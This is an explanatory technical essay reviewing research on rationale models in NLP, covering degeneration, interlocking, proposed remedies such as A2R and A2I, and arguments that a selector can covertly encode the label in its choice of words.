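*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* named this failure *degeneration*. The rationale signals the label through trivial features such as punctuation or position. In the paper's toy example, a selector keeps the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. A classifier that can tell first words from last words will predict every label correctly. The rationale does very well on the joint objective because it is only one word long and sufficient for the prediction, but it does not explain why a text is negative or positive.

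Two years later the same four researchers described a different failure. In *interlocking*, the classifier overfits to a poor selection and then penalises the selector for trying a better one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, use a text with two sentences, A and B, where A is the better guide to the label. Their example has these losses:

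| | Classifier fitted to A | Classifier fitted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps B | 20 | 2 |

Suppose that, after a bad start, the selector keeps B and the classifier is fitted to B. If only the selector switches to A, the loss rises from 2 to 10, because the classifier has not learned to use A. If only the classifier switches, the loss rises to 20. It falls to 1 only if both switch.

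Changing the selector gradually does not help either. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the selector keeps A. The expected loss is $2 + 8\pi$ with the classifier fitted to B and $20 - 19\pi$ with the one fitted to A. If we use the better classifier at each value of $\pi$, the loss rises from 2 at $\pi = 0$ to 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$, then falls to 1 at $\pi = 1$. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss has this general shape. For any fixed classifier, the expected loss is linear in the selection probabilities, and the minimum of many linear functions is concave, meaning that it bulges upward. Gradient descent moves downhill to one end or the other, so it can settle at the end with the higher loss.

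In interlocking, a solution with a lower loss exists but training cannot reach it. Degeneration is harder to fix because, if the selector can predict the label from the full text, the full-stop code already has a prediction loss of zero, and a better search method cannot improve on that loss. A full stop also contains no evidence about the label, whereas sentence B may contain some, though less than A.

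Papers do not always use the two names consistently. Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, use "degeneration" for merely poor selections and "rationalization failure" for a selector that passes its own prediction through the mask.

To provoke interlocking, Yu and colleagues trained the classifier on the first sentence of each beer review before joint training began. Reviews usually open with the beer's appearance, so the first sentence is almost never the right rationale for smell or palate. After 20 rounds of pretraining, the original model selected the first sentence in 80.5% of test reviews for smell and in all of them for palate. Its F1 scores against human annotations were 11.0 for smell and 0.6 for palate. Accuracy on palate was still 75.6%, compared with 83.8% in ordinary training.

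This experiment induces interlocking artificially, but a milder form also arises in ordinary training. When trained on smell or palate, the model selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews throughout the first seven passes over the data. Yu and colleagues saw no severe interlocking for appearance.

### Correlations that the selector creates

Liu and colleagues trace degeneration to a statistical mistake in earlier work, which treated the rationales as if they were an ordinary sample from the data. Let $T$ be a trivial pattern, such as a full stop, and $Y$ the label. In the data the two are independent, so $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$. But the classifier is trained on $T$ only where the selector $g$ has kept it, so it learns $P(Y \mid T, g)$, which can differ greatly from $P(Y)$. In the example above, half of all reviews that contain a full stop are positive, but among rationales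 that contain one, the positive share rises from 60% to 80% and then to 100%. The selector's choice of words comes to depend on the label because its parameters depend on earlier texts and their labels.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used beer reviews labelled for smell. They trained the selector only on the penalties for length and breaks, so it kept about 10% of the words without regard to the label. A classifier trained on these random selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full texts scored only about 58% on the same selections. Liu and colleagues conclude that the selections contained little sentiment and that the first classifier had learned trivial patterns.

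The first classifier also did poorly on validation reviews, so memorisation is part of the result. Apart from a few real sentiment words, the selected words were related to the labels only by chance, and a large enough network can memorise chance patterns in its training data. The experiment shows how readily a classifier fits an arbitrary selection, which is the first half of the loop. It doesn't show the second half, in which the selector turns a chance pattern into a code that also works on new reviews.

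The 58% may also understate the sentiment in random selections, because the full-text classifier was not trained on texts with nine tenths of the words missing. In a similar test on appearance, with balanced classes, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports 65.7% accuracy for a model trained on a random 10% of the words, 72.3% with 20%, and 87.6% with the full texts.

Correlations already in the data, such as the one between palate and smell ratings, are a separate problem, which *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang et al., 2020) addresses. One of the failures listed in *FR* looks like an example. To predict whether a hotel was clean, the model kept words about breakfast and friendly staff, which are meaningful and plausibly correlated with the label but are not about cleanliness.

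For a single punctuation mark, counting can tell the two problems apart. If full stops are no more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, but are much more common in the rationales of positive reviews than in those of negative ones, the selector created the correlation. Multi-word patterns would be harder to check this way. Liu and colleagues kept correlations in the data low by using the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had chosen for that purpose.

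The two problems can also occur together. Following the setup in *Invariant Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, so that the mark matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The mark was therefore predictive, though less so than the right sentence. At 80%, the original model still selected the first sentence in 99.9% of test reviews for smell. The correlation had led the model to the first sentence early in training, and interlocking then kept it from switching to the right one.

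### A classifier for the complement

If the rationale is only a full stop, the useful words are all still in the complement. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the complement. The selector's loss gains the term

$$\max\big(0,\; L_{\text{rationale}} - L_{\text{complement}} + h\big),$$

where each $L$ is the prediction loss of the network that reads those words and $h$ is a fixed margin. The term is zero only when the complement predicts the label worse than the rationale by at least $h$. The third network learns to use whatever evidence the selector leaves behind, and the selector learns to leave less.

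With 20% of the words selected, this raised recall against human marks from 80.0% to 85.2%. It helped most in a variant where the selector also receives a label predicted from the full text, which makes a code easier to form. Without the third network, adding that label lowered precision with 10% of the words selected from 86.1% to 68.4%, even though accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%. With the third network, precision was 85.7%.

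The complement still carried information about the label. On a harder dataset, made up only of sentences about appearance, a network predicted the label from the complement with 74.6% accuracy under the original design and 73.2% under the new one, compared with 87.1% for a classifier given the full text. The limit on rationale length, here an average of eight words, may be part of the reason, since a review with more clues than the rationale can hold must leave some in the complement.

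The difference was somewhat larger for human readers. Shown only the complement, they guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5% of the time for the original model and 58.0% for the variant with both additions, and they said there were too few clues in 43.5% and 54.0% of cases, respectively. But even if a classifier could not predict the label from the complement, the rationale could still contain a hidden code.

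### A2R's second classifier

A2R, the remedy that Yu and colleagues propose for interlocking, also adds a network, but this one is a second classifier that reads the whole text, with each word or sentence weighted by the selector. The ordinary classifier gets only the parts with the highest weights. Training teaches both classifiers to predict the label and penalises differences between their predictions. The selector gets its feedback only through the second classifier. Because that classifier always has some access to the better sentence, its feedback can lead the selector to give that sentence more weight. After training, only the selector and the ordinary classifier remain, so the classifier in use still reads only the rationale.

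Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the classifier, the loss for the weighted version is convex, so it has no poor local minimum where training can get stuck. On beer reviews with ordinary training, A2R raised F1 from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell. For appearance, where there was little interlocking to correct, F1 changed by 0.1.

In the pretraining test, A2R recovered from most of the bad starting points but not the worst one. After 20 rounds of pretraining on first sentences, its F1 for palate was 0.6, the same as the original model's. Yu and colleagues then removed the penalty on differences between the classifiers. This should have eliminated interlocking, but the model still failed. They suspect that the pretrained classifier assigned such high probabilities to its predictions that it provided almost no gradient.

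A follow-up paper, *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022), objects that A2R is not guaranteed to escape interlocking and has a parameter to tune. The second objection seems minor, since A2R did reasonably well with that parameter anywhere from 0.1 to 2. A bigger worry is that the gain for palate did not carry over when the *FR* researchers rebuilt A2R to select single words instead of sentences. Its F1 for palate was then 57.4, against 65.5 for the original design, though it still led for smell, 63.2 to 58.1.

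### One encoder for both networks

Both networks contain an *encoder*, which turns each word into a vector that reflects its context. In *FR*, the selector and the classifier share one encoder and differ only in a small final layer. The encoder has to process full texts to select words, so the classifier's encoder is no longer trained on rationales alone. The two networks also learn at the same speed because they share most of their parameters.

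At a selection rate close to that of the annotators, F1 rose from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance, from 58.1 to 73.4 for smell and from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate. The shared encoder also did far better than A2R after pretraining on first sentences:

| Aspect and rounds of pretraining | Original F1 | A2R F1 | Shared encoder F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| Smell, 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 |
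| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 57.7 |
| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the shared-encoder model could pick single words, while the figures for the other two models come from Yu and colleagues, whose selectors had to keep whole sentences.

*FR* also offers a proof that, if the model fits the data perfectly, its classifier gives the same output for every rationale made up only of uninformative words, so it could not use a hyphen as a code. *FR* acknowledges that the analysis assumes an idealised model. The proof also has a gap. One step concludes that the selector kept the same words both times because the two predictions are equal, but different selections can lead to the same prediction.

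Experiments conflict on whether a shared encoder prevents the selector from passing the label through a code. *FR* planted a code directly by pretraining the selector to keep or drop the first word of a text according to the label. When the pretrained selector's choice matched the label about 71% of the time, joint training for palate ended with an F1 of 58.1 for the shared encoder and 10.8 for the original design. Hu and Yu ran a similar test and, at the corresponding level, got an F1 of 0.4 for the shared encoder, with an accuracy of 86.9%. The setups may differ in ways that matter, but with results this inconsistent, the shared encoder is not dependable protection against a code.

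Hu and Yu's own method, G-RAT, trains a guidance network on the full text. The network gives each word a weight, with random noise added. The selector learns to match these weights early in training, and later the classifier learns to match the guidance network's predictions. In the same test, G-RAT's F1 was 50.4, but at the next level up it was 1.1, with an accuracy of 82.6%.

### Learning rates, noise and a different loss

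The step-size experiments in *FR* suggest an even simpler remedy, slowing the classifier down. A 2023 paper, *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, gives the two networks different learning rates. A slower classifier has less time to fit the selector's accidental early choices. *FR* itself does not tune the rates because doing so takes work, especially in models with more than two networks. Changing the rates also leaves the objective the same, so a full-stop code is still a perfect solution if training finds it.

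Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) inject noise into the selected rationales. A code that depends on one punctuation mark should become less reliable if the noise can disturb that mark, though a selector could in principle repeat the signal in several places. When Liu and colleagues added noise injection to the original model, F1 rose in all three hotel settings but in only four of nine beer settings, and for palate it fell at every selection rate.

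Another option is to train the networks separately. FRESH does this with importance scores. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, do it with a genetic search, which tries many candidates and varies the better ones. They argue that earlier remedies only reduce interlocking. A global search can get past the rise in loss between selecting one sentence and selecting another, but it would not remove a code that already has the lowest possible loss.

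A 2025 proposal replaces the cross-entropy loss with one based on the norm, or length, of the vector in the network's final layer, according to Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the proposal. The selector is then no longer rewarded directly for a correct label, the reward that drove the full-stop loop. A long vector would suggest that the network responds strongly to the selected words, though not necessarily for a good reason.

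### A2I: attacking the classifier to find its codes

An adversary can also search for the codes directly. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained one selector on texts of a given class, a competing selector on texts of the other class, and a third network to tell their rationales apart. If commas stand for "negative", the competitor can pick commas from positive texts, so the only words it can't copy are those that are scarce in the other class.

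Their argument that this prevents degeneration treats a text as an unordered collection of words that occur independently given the class, so it doesn't cover codes based on position. In results collected in *FR*, F1 rose from 56.2 to 59.9 for appearance but fell from 57.3 to 40.1 for smell.

A2I, the method of Liu and colleagues, applies a similar idea to the classifier. It adds an *attacker*, a second selector that learns to pick words from a text so that the classifier predicts the wrong label. If the classifier has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review. Training then alternates between two steps:

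1. The attacker learns to pick words that flip the classifier's prediction.
2. The selector and classifier train as usual, and the classifier also learns to answer 50/50 on the attacker's words.

A mixed review could cause trouble here, because the attacker may pick real praise from a negative review and training would then teach the classifier to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. Say the selector keeps a phrase in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews, and the attacker picks it in a share $P_2$ of negative ones. The probability of "positive" that the classifier gives for this phrase settles at

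$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}.$$

That value is 0.95 for real praise found in 90% of positive and 10% of negative reviews. It is 0.75 even if the praise is equally common in both, so the classifier still gets the label right.

The same formula applies to a full stop, which appears in every review. If the selector always keeps it in positive reviews and the attacker always picks it from negative ones, the classifier still gives "positive" a probability of 0.75. The code would still produce correct labels, but with a loss of 0.29 per positive review, compared with 0.05 for the real praise. On this calculation, A2I gives a code a higher loss than good evidence but does not make it impossible.

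The table gives F1 scores for beer reviews, with about 10% of the words selected by the rationale models:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| Noise injection | 56.2 | 59.8 | 46.2 |
| Shared encoder | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 |
| Original design with A2I | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 |
| Shared encoder with A2I | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 |
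| Llama-3.1-8B, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 |

The largest gain in the nine beer settings is for appearance, from 48.8 to 57.8, and the smallest is 0.9, for palate at 20%. Annotators marked 18.5% of the words for appearance, so a model that keeps only 10% can reach an F1 of at most about 70. With BERT, scores were much lower overall, but A2I still raised the shared encoder's F1 for appearance from 26.4 to 33.6.

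Each text result comes from a single random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that improvement across twelve settings, nine for beer and three for hotels, is enough evidence. This does make pure luck unlikely, but the settings share a seed and several share a dataset, so they are not twelve independent trials. Jain and colleagues had also found that accuracy varied widely between seeds in a related model. A gain of 9 points is probably real, but a gain of 1 point might not appear in a second run.

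Liu and colleagues also measured how often the attacker flipped the label. They call the success rate against the original model "remarkably high", while with A2I it was around 50%, close to chance. They take this as proof that the original classifier had learned trivial patterns, but the evidence is weaker than that, because an attacker can also flip a label by selecting real criticism from a mostly positive review. The low rate with A2I is also partly a result of its training, which teaches the classifier to answer 50/50 on the attacker's selections.

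The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model from 2024, is only a rough guide. Like the rationale models, the fine-tuned version was trained on labels but not on human-marked rationales. A2I with the original design beat it for smell and palate but not for appearance. On hotel reviews, A2I scored higher for location (51.7 to 46.8) but lower for service (47.1 to 53.3) and cleanliness (36.4 to 39.9). Liu and colleagues could not set the length of Llama's rationales, and they did not report its accuracy because about half of its answers on some hotel data named no class. Llama also reads the entire review before it lists any words, so it lacks even the limited guarantee that rationale models give, that the classifier saw only the selected words.

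## Whether a rationale explains a prediction when its selection is unexplained

Zheng and colleagues argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that a rationale does not explain a prediction to someone who doesn't know why the selector chose those words. Their argument would apply even if every remedy for degeneration worked and the model always selected sensible words about the right aspect of the beer. They dispute the whole-model reading of the claim, in which the rationale explains why the selector and classifier together gave this text this label.

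### The argument premise by premise

1. The classifier's prediction results from the rationale, because the classifier reads nothing else.
2. The selector reads the whole text. If it is a flexible neural network, it can work out the label before it selects anything.
3. It can pass this label on through its choice of words, in a form that the classifier learns to read.
4. The selector has then made the real decision, and the rationale is no easier to understand than the selector is.
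5. Someone who doesn't understand the selector can't rule this out by looking at the rationale.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting an unexplained rationale and the resulting prediction is no different from accepting the output of an ordinary black-box classifier.

Premise 1 is undisputed. Premise 2 is hard to deny, since ordinary classifiers routinely predict labels from full texts. The other three need support, so Zheng and colleagues construct a counterexample.

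### One word for positive, two for negative

The counterexample has three parts. An ordinary neural classifier $c'$ reads the whole text and predicts positive or negative. A selector $s'$ then keeps the first word if $c'$ predicted positive, and the first two words if it predicted negative. A second classifier $c$ learns to reproduce the predictions of $c'$ from the kept words alone.

Suppose the text is "pours flat but smells wonderful" and the label is for smell. $c'$ predicts positive, $s'$ keeps "pours", and $c$ receives one word and predicts positive. If we change "wonderful" to "rancid", $c'$ predicts negative, $s'$ keeps "pours flat", and $c$ receives two words and predicts negative. Since $c$ only has to tell one word from two, the chain can be as accurate as $c'$ on any text of two words or more. Both rationales are short and are all that $c$ reads, but neither contains the word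 that determined the prediction, "wonderful" in the first text and "rancid" in the second.

Few people would accept "pours" as an explanation of anything, so Zheng and colleagues disguise the model by making its rationales look more plausible. The new $s'$ keeps the three most positive words if $c'$ predicts positive and the three most negative if it predicts negative. It finds them by comparing each word's vector with those of words on existing positive and negative lists. Take this invented film review: "A dull, clumsy, pointless first hour gives way to a funny, tender, beautiful second." If $c'$ predicts positive, the rationale is "funny tender beautiful". If it predicts negative, the rationale is "dull clumsy pointless". Either rationale would look right next to its prediction, and $c$ may even use the words' meanings as a person would. Yet neither shows why $c'$ predicted positive or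 negative. The reason could be the phrase "gives way to", the number of commas or anything else in the text.

Anyone who inspected this model would still find $c'$ inside it. The last step removes it by *distillation*, training one network to imitate another. A program runs $c'$ and $s'$ on many texts, records the masks, and trains a single network $s$ to produce the same masks. The resulting model is $s$ followed by $c$, which has the same parts as any other rationale model. Zheng and colleagues add that nobody needs to build $c'$ on purpose, because a flexible selector could learn the same behaviour in ordinary joint training.

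Two published designs have a similar outline. FRESH also chains a full-text model, a selection rule and a second classifier, and one variant includes the distillation step. FRESH doesn't necessarily use a code, though. Its rule keeps a fixed share of the words, so the number of words can't signal the label. Its importance scores need not depend on the support model's prediction, but nothing in the design prevents them from doing so.

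The label-aware selector in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* comes closer, since it receives a label predicted from the full text. But the paper warns that such a selector only has to encode the label. In one example, a review compares a beer's look to swamp water, and this version kept ". looks", "no" and "no". After the researchers added a complement classifier, the model kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

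### Why a complement classifier does not exclude the code

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* requires a good rationale to meet three conditions. The rationale must predict the label as well as the full text does, the rest of the text (the complement) must predict it worse by some margin, and the rationale must be short and consist of few pieces. The paper argues that the second condition rules out degeneration, because a selector that passes on a code leaves the useful words in the complement.

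Zheng and colleagues reply that a selector can keep all the real evidence and also keep the first word or the first two words as a signal, and that the classifier can base its prediction on the signal alone. They add that keeping the evidence helps hide the problem, because it makes the rationale look more reasonable.

Taken literally, their version is flawed because the complement also reveals the mask, since it has a gap wherever the rationale has a word. In "this film is warm and funny", the second word, "film", stays in the complement, but in "this film is dull and clumsy" it moves to the rationale. A good complement classifier could learn to read the code from whether "film" is missing, and training would then penalise the selector.

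A small change repairs the argument. Suppose the selector keeps all the evidence plus one "a" if the verdict is positive, or one "the" if it is negative, each time from a place where either word would fit. The complement then has a gap in both cases, and it is hard to tell from the complement which word is missing. This selection can meet all three conditions. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proves that any selection that meets them is a global optimum of its training loss, so the proof covers this selection, which encodes the verdict, as well as one that does not.

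The complement classifier makes a code less useful. If the rationale has to contain the evidence, the classifier that receives the rationale can often predict the label from that evidence, and adding "a" or "the" reduces the loss very little. A code would help more with mixed reviews, or where the length limit forces the selector to leave evidence out.

### Evidence collectors, embeddings and users

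Zheng and colleagues also argue that the selector should be an "unbiased evidence collector" that marks everything relevant, leaving the classifier to weigh the evidence for each label and decide. An unbiased selector would pass all six adjectives in the invented film review to the classifier. Checking that a selector works this way would again require understanding it.

The usual training objective favours one-sided selections over balanced ones. If the label is positive, keeping a negative word such as "dull" adds to the length penalty and probably makes the classifier less sure of the right answer, so leaving it out gives a lower loss. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, think that a selector could act as a true summariser if it had no access to the task. They knew of no model with that property.

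Zheng and colleagues also compare the rationale to an *embedding*, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. In an image classifier, a large network turns a picture into an embedding, and a simple linear layer predicts the class from it. Embeddings have some interpretable structure, since similar pictures tend to get similar ones. But people rarely treat the embedding as the explanation of a prediction, because the network that produced it is a black box. Zheng and colleagues see the rationale the same way, as a condensed feature that a black box produces for the next step, and they don't think it matters that the rationale is made of words.

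The analogy holds for where the rationale came from, but less well for what a person can do with the result. Anyone can read six words and know that the classifier received no others, while an embedding may mix information from the whole picture. However, the image classifier's last step is a weighted sum that a person can inspect, whereas a rationale model's last step is usually another neural network. Zheng and colleagues also argue that if the field already accepts a black-box classifier, and the selector is a black box too, it is unclear which part of the model is interpretable.

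Zheng and colleagues argue on practical grounds that an explanation should help users understand how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Users therefore need to know both how the input leads to the explanation and how the explanation leads to the output. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pruthi and colleagues for a similar view. A reader who sees the phrase about a ruby red-amber colour and a five-star prediction has some idea of how the phrase leads to the prediction. Without knowing how the model selected the phrase, the reader can't say what would happen to the prediction if the reviewer had disliked the taste.

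### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier described two failures that Zheng and colleagues trace to the same root, a selector that nobody understands. They call the first a *Trojan explanation*. The rationale contains information that the classifier uses, but in a form that users wouldn't expect. They list three kinds:

- The mask alone signals the label, for example by selecting words near the beginning or near the end of the text.
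- An arbitrary feature of the selected words signals it, such as commas for one class and full stops for another, or the number of capital letters.
- One class is the default. A selector for news topics might pass on telling words for sport, business and science, and filler for everything else, so that filler comes to mean "world news".

The one-or-two-word code is of the first kind. What counts as a Trojan depends on what a user expects, so Jacovi and Goldberg see no way to list every possible Trojan and train against it. Trojans can also cause the opposite harm to that of the disguised model, because a user who sees a selection that looks random may lose trust in a well-founded prediction.

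With a *dominant selector*, the classifier may interpret the selected words exactly as a user would, but the selector has already determined the prediction from other words. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly predicts negative. In their example, "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", since people also write "not disappointed", and changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But the selector has learned from human-marked rationales, and people avoid citing a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. The selector therefore settles on negative because of "Iran" but gives the classifier "disappointed".

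The classifier can still predict confidently from the weaker word. Suppose "disappointed" appears in 1,000 reviews, 600 of them negative, so the word alone indicates a negative review with 60% probability. If the selector passes it on only in 500 reviews that it has already judged negative, and 475 of those are negative, the classifier learns to predict "negative" with 95% probability when it sees the word. The increase comes from the selector's hidden decision. The full stop became predictive in the same way, but "disappointed" is a plausible rationale, so a user has no reason to be suspicious. Someone debugging the model would conclude that it had overfitted to the word.

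Training on human marks caused this failure by teaching the selector which words look acceptable. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject plausibility as the solution. In their view, users want to understand the decision rather than be persuaded of it, and a model built to persuade is an ethical problem.

Their other example is a long, mixed review of a book holder. The reviewer finds it nice, sturdy and big enough for calculus textbooks, but also a bit expensive, with clamps that tend to fall off. Two fictional models both predict positive. The first selects only the word "nice", while the second selects passages that summarise the review. The first model's selector must have made the decision already, because a classifier that reads only "nice" can hardly predict anything else. If a user claims that the holder's sturdiness played no part in that decision, the rationale can't confirm or refute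 it. The second model seems safer because the user assumes that the selector summarised first and the classifier decided afterwards, but nothing in the architecture enforces this.

Jacovi and Goldberg generalise from this, arguing that people interpret highlighted words either as a summary, made before any decision and containing what the decision needed, or as evidence, picked afterwards to support a decision. A rationale model doesn't guarantee that either interpretation is correct. It selects words before it predicts, so they aren't evidence for an earlier decision. They may not be a summary either, because the selector may have made a hidden prediction of its own before choosing them, with a second prediction following the selection.

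### Predict, select, verify

Their proposal is to bring the first prediction into the open. The classifier $c$ reads the full text and predicts $\hat{y} = c(x)$. A selector then looks for a mask $m$ such that

$$c(m \odot x) = \hat{y},$$

and the program verifies the match by running the classifier on the selected words. The selector can't influence the decision, which the classifier has already made, and accuracy doesn't suffer because the prediction comes from the full text. The selected words are now evidence that supports the prediction, with no claim to be all of it. Since the classifier reads everything, this is no longer a rationale model in the sense used here.

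Many masks can pass the verification, so Jacovi and Goldberg add a rule for finding informative ones. The rule is based on the observation that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. The user names an alternative label and selects words that should support it. If the classifier predicts the alternative from these words alone, the program searches by brute force for the smallest set of additional words that restores the original prediction.

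In one of their examples, a BERT classifier labeled a business story headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit" as science and technology. Given the body of the story without the headline, the classifier correctly predicted business. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" and "Users" restored the mistake. This is useful for debugging because it points to particular words in the headline.

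Zheng and colleagues object to choosing the rationale after the prediction, because they want the prediction to result from the rationale. They also object that the contrastive procedure runs the classifier on texts with some words masked. These texts are out-of-distribution, or unlike those the classifier was trained on, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary.

To guard against this, Jacovi and Goldberg chose BERT, which was originally trained to fill in masked words, and included randomly highlighted texts when they trained it on the task. This weakens the second objection but doesn't remove it. The search tries many masks and stops at one that flips the prediction, so it may well find unusual masks on which the classifier behaves oddly, even if the classifier does well on random ones.

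A rationale can pass verification and still omit the word that drove the prediction, a problem neither side discusses at length. Suppose the classifier reads the full review about Iran and predicts negative because of "Iran". A selector could offer "disappointed", and if the classifier also predicts negative from that word alone, the verification succeeds. The claim that "disappointed" supports the decision is then true, but the user still hasn't learned about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg concede a similar problem with "nice" in the book-holder review, which they consider poor evidence even under the new order. The contrastive search has a better chance of revealing "Iran", because if the user starts from "interesting movie", the program may find that adding "Iran" is enough to flip the prediction.

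### What the exclusion guarantee covers

Defenders of rationale models can point to a guarantee that attention lacks, which *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls "certification of exclusion". Unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction, whereas a word with a low attention weight can still have a large effect. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) likewise states that the prediction relies solely on the rationale, but adds that this doesn't make the rationale plausible.

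The guarantee that unselected words don't affect the prediction holds for the classifier with the mask fixed, but not for the whole model, because the selector computes a new mask whenever the text changes. In the counterexample, "wonderful" is never in the rationale, but changing it to "rancid" reverses the prediction. The guarantee also covers only the unselected words themselves, not their positions, which the classifier still receives if the model replaces those words with zeros.

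An unexplained selection matters most when someone wants to show that a model did not use certain information. Jain and colleagues motivate their method partly by the need to find out whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. If a rationale leaves out every word that reveals a person's gender, the classifier never receives those words, but the selector does and may have picked the other words because of them.

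The guarantee would hold for the whole model on a given text if no change to the unselected words could alter the mask. We can test this by changing some of those words and rerunning the selector, but we can't try every change. With a 20-word rationale from a 145-word review and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{500}$ ways to fill the other 125 places. Testing a sample of changes can show that the mask depends on the unselected words. If no change in the sample alters the mask, that makes dependence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

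### Explaining the data instead of the model

Someone who wants to know what makes beer drinkers give five stars may not care how the selector works. Liu and colleagues describe rationale models as a way to explain the link between texts and labels, so they can set aside part of the argument. If the selected words really are the reason for the label, it doesn't matter that the selector chose them by first predicting the label internally.

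This reply works better against the disguised counterexample than against the plain one. "Funny tender beautiful" may well be why a review is positive, regardless of what happened inside $c'$. But "pours" is not why a beer smells good, so the one-or-two-word code doesn't explain the data either.

The reply also gives up the argument from the architecture. The fact that the classifier saw only these words is evidence about the classifier, but not about why reviewers give five stars. Liu and colleagues accept this and ask whether a rationale that is faithful to the model is also faithful to the dataset. Answering that requires evidence about the data, for instance that the selected words are associated with the label even in texts where no selector has picked them.

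Liu and colleagues read Zheng and colleagues as showing that degeneration is more complicated than people had thought, and that some remedies aren't guaranteed to prevent it. They trace the problem to correlations that the selector creates between the label and unrelated patterns. That diagnosis fits the one-or-two-word code but not the disguised version, whose words are correlated with the label in the original data. Correcting the selector's sampling would therefore not remove its hidden decision in the disguised version.

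### Whether the demand for explanation ever ends

A defender could also say that the demand to explain the selector leads to a regress. Suppose a third network marks the words that led the selector to its choice. That network also reads the whole text, so explaining why it marked those words would require a fourth network, and so on. Zheng and colleagues already accept that the classifier is unexplained, and it isn't obvious why they shouldn't accept the same of the selector.

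More can be hidden in the selector than in the classifier, however, because the selector uses the whole text, while the classifier uses only a few words that the user can see. The regress starts only if every explanation must come from another neural network. A selector that keeps every word found on a published list needs no further explanation, since anyone can apply the list by hand.

Selecting words from a list would probably reduce accuracy, but a neural selector's choices are much harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues say there is no standard method for interpreting such a selector. A method that explained how a network reads a whole text and picks out words might also work on ordinary classifiers, which would leave less reason to build a rationale model. I think this is a more serious difficulty than the regress itself.

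### From a possible failure to an actual one

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers keep refuting explanation methods by counterexample. They expect such counterexamples will always be found, since no simplified explanation is perfectly faithful. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

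This complaint applies only partly to Zheng and colleagues. They attack the inference from "the classifier sees only the rationale" to "the rationale explains the prediction". A single model for which the first is true and the second false refutes that inference, however rare such models are. But Zheng and colleagues wrote the one-or-two-word rule by hand, so it doesn't show how often training produces anything like it.

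The full stops and hyphens in earlier experiments suggest that codes arise in training. Jacovi and Goldberg also found that a separate network could predict the decisions of trained rationale models from the mask alone better than chance, though sometimes only barely. They note that this doesn't prove that the classifier uses the signal. A selector that picks out praise and complaints without using a code could still produce masks of different shapes, because people complain at greater length.

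## How the choice of words can carry the label

In Zheng and colleagues' first-word counterexample, the mask carries the label, but it follows a rule they wrote by hand. The same year, *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found masks that encode the label in trained models and proved that the usual training objective favours them.

### One pixel per digit

They got their most striking result on images of handwritten digits, using L2X, a 2018 method with the same structure as a rationale model. Its selector reads all 784 pixels of an image and keeps a fixed number of them, its classifier receives only those pixels, and the two networks train together. With one pixel per image, the classifier named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that read whole images.

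The brightness of one pixel is poor evidence for any digit. Jethani and colleagues checked this with a separate classifier trained on images with random pixels hidden, so it could learn what pixel values indicate but not what this selector's choices indicate. From the same single pixels, it got 11.4% of the digits right, about the same as guessing. This figure may be somewhat low, because the classifier had hardly ever seen so few pixels in training. Even so, most of the gap must come from the pixel's location. The selector recognises the digit and picks a location that stands for it, and the selector's own classifier has learned which location stands for which digit.

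Jethani and colleagues chose the single-pixel limit by trying limits from 1 to 200 pixels and taking the smallest that kept accuracy within 5% of the full network's. This rule favours codes, because a code needs fewer pixels than real evidence does. With a limit of 50, L2X might have looked more sensible.

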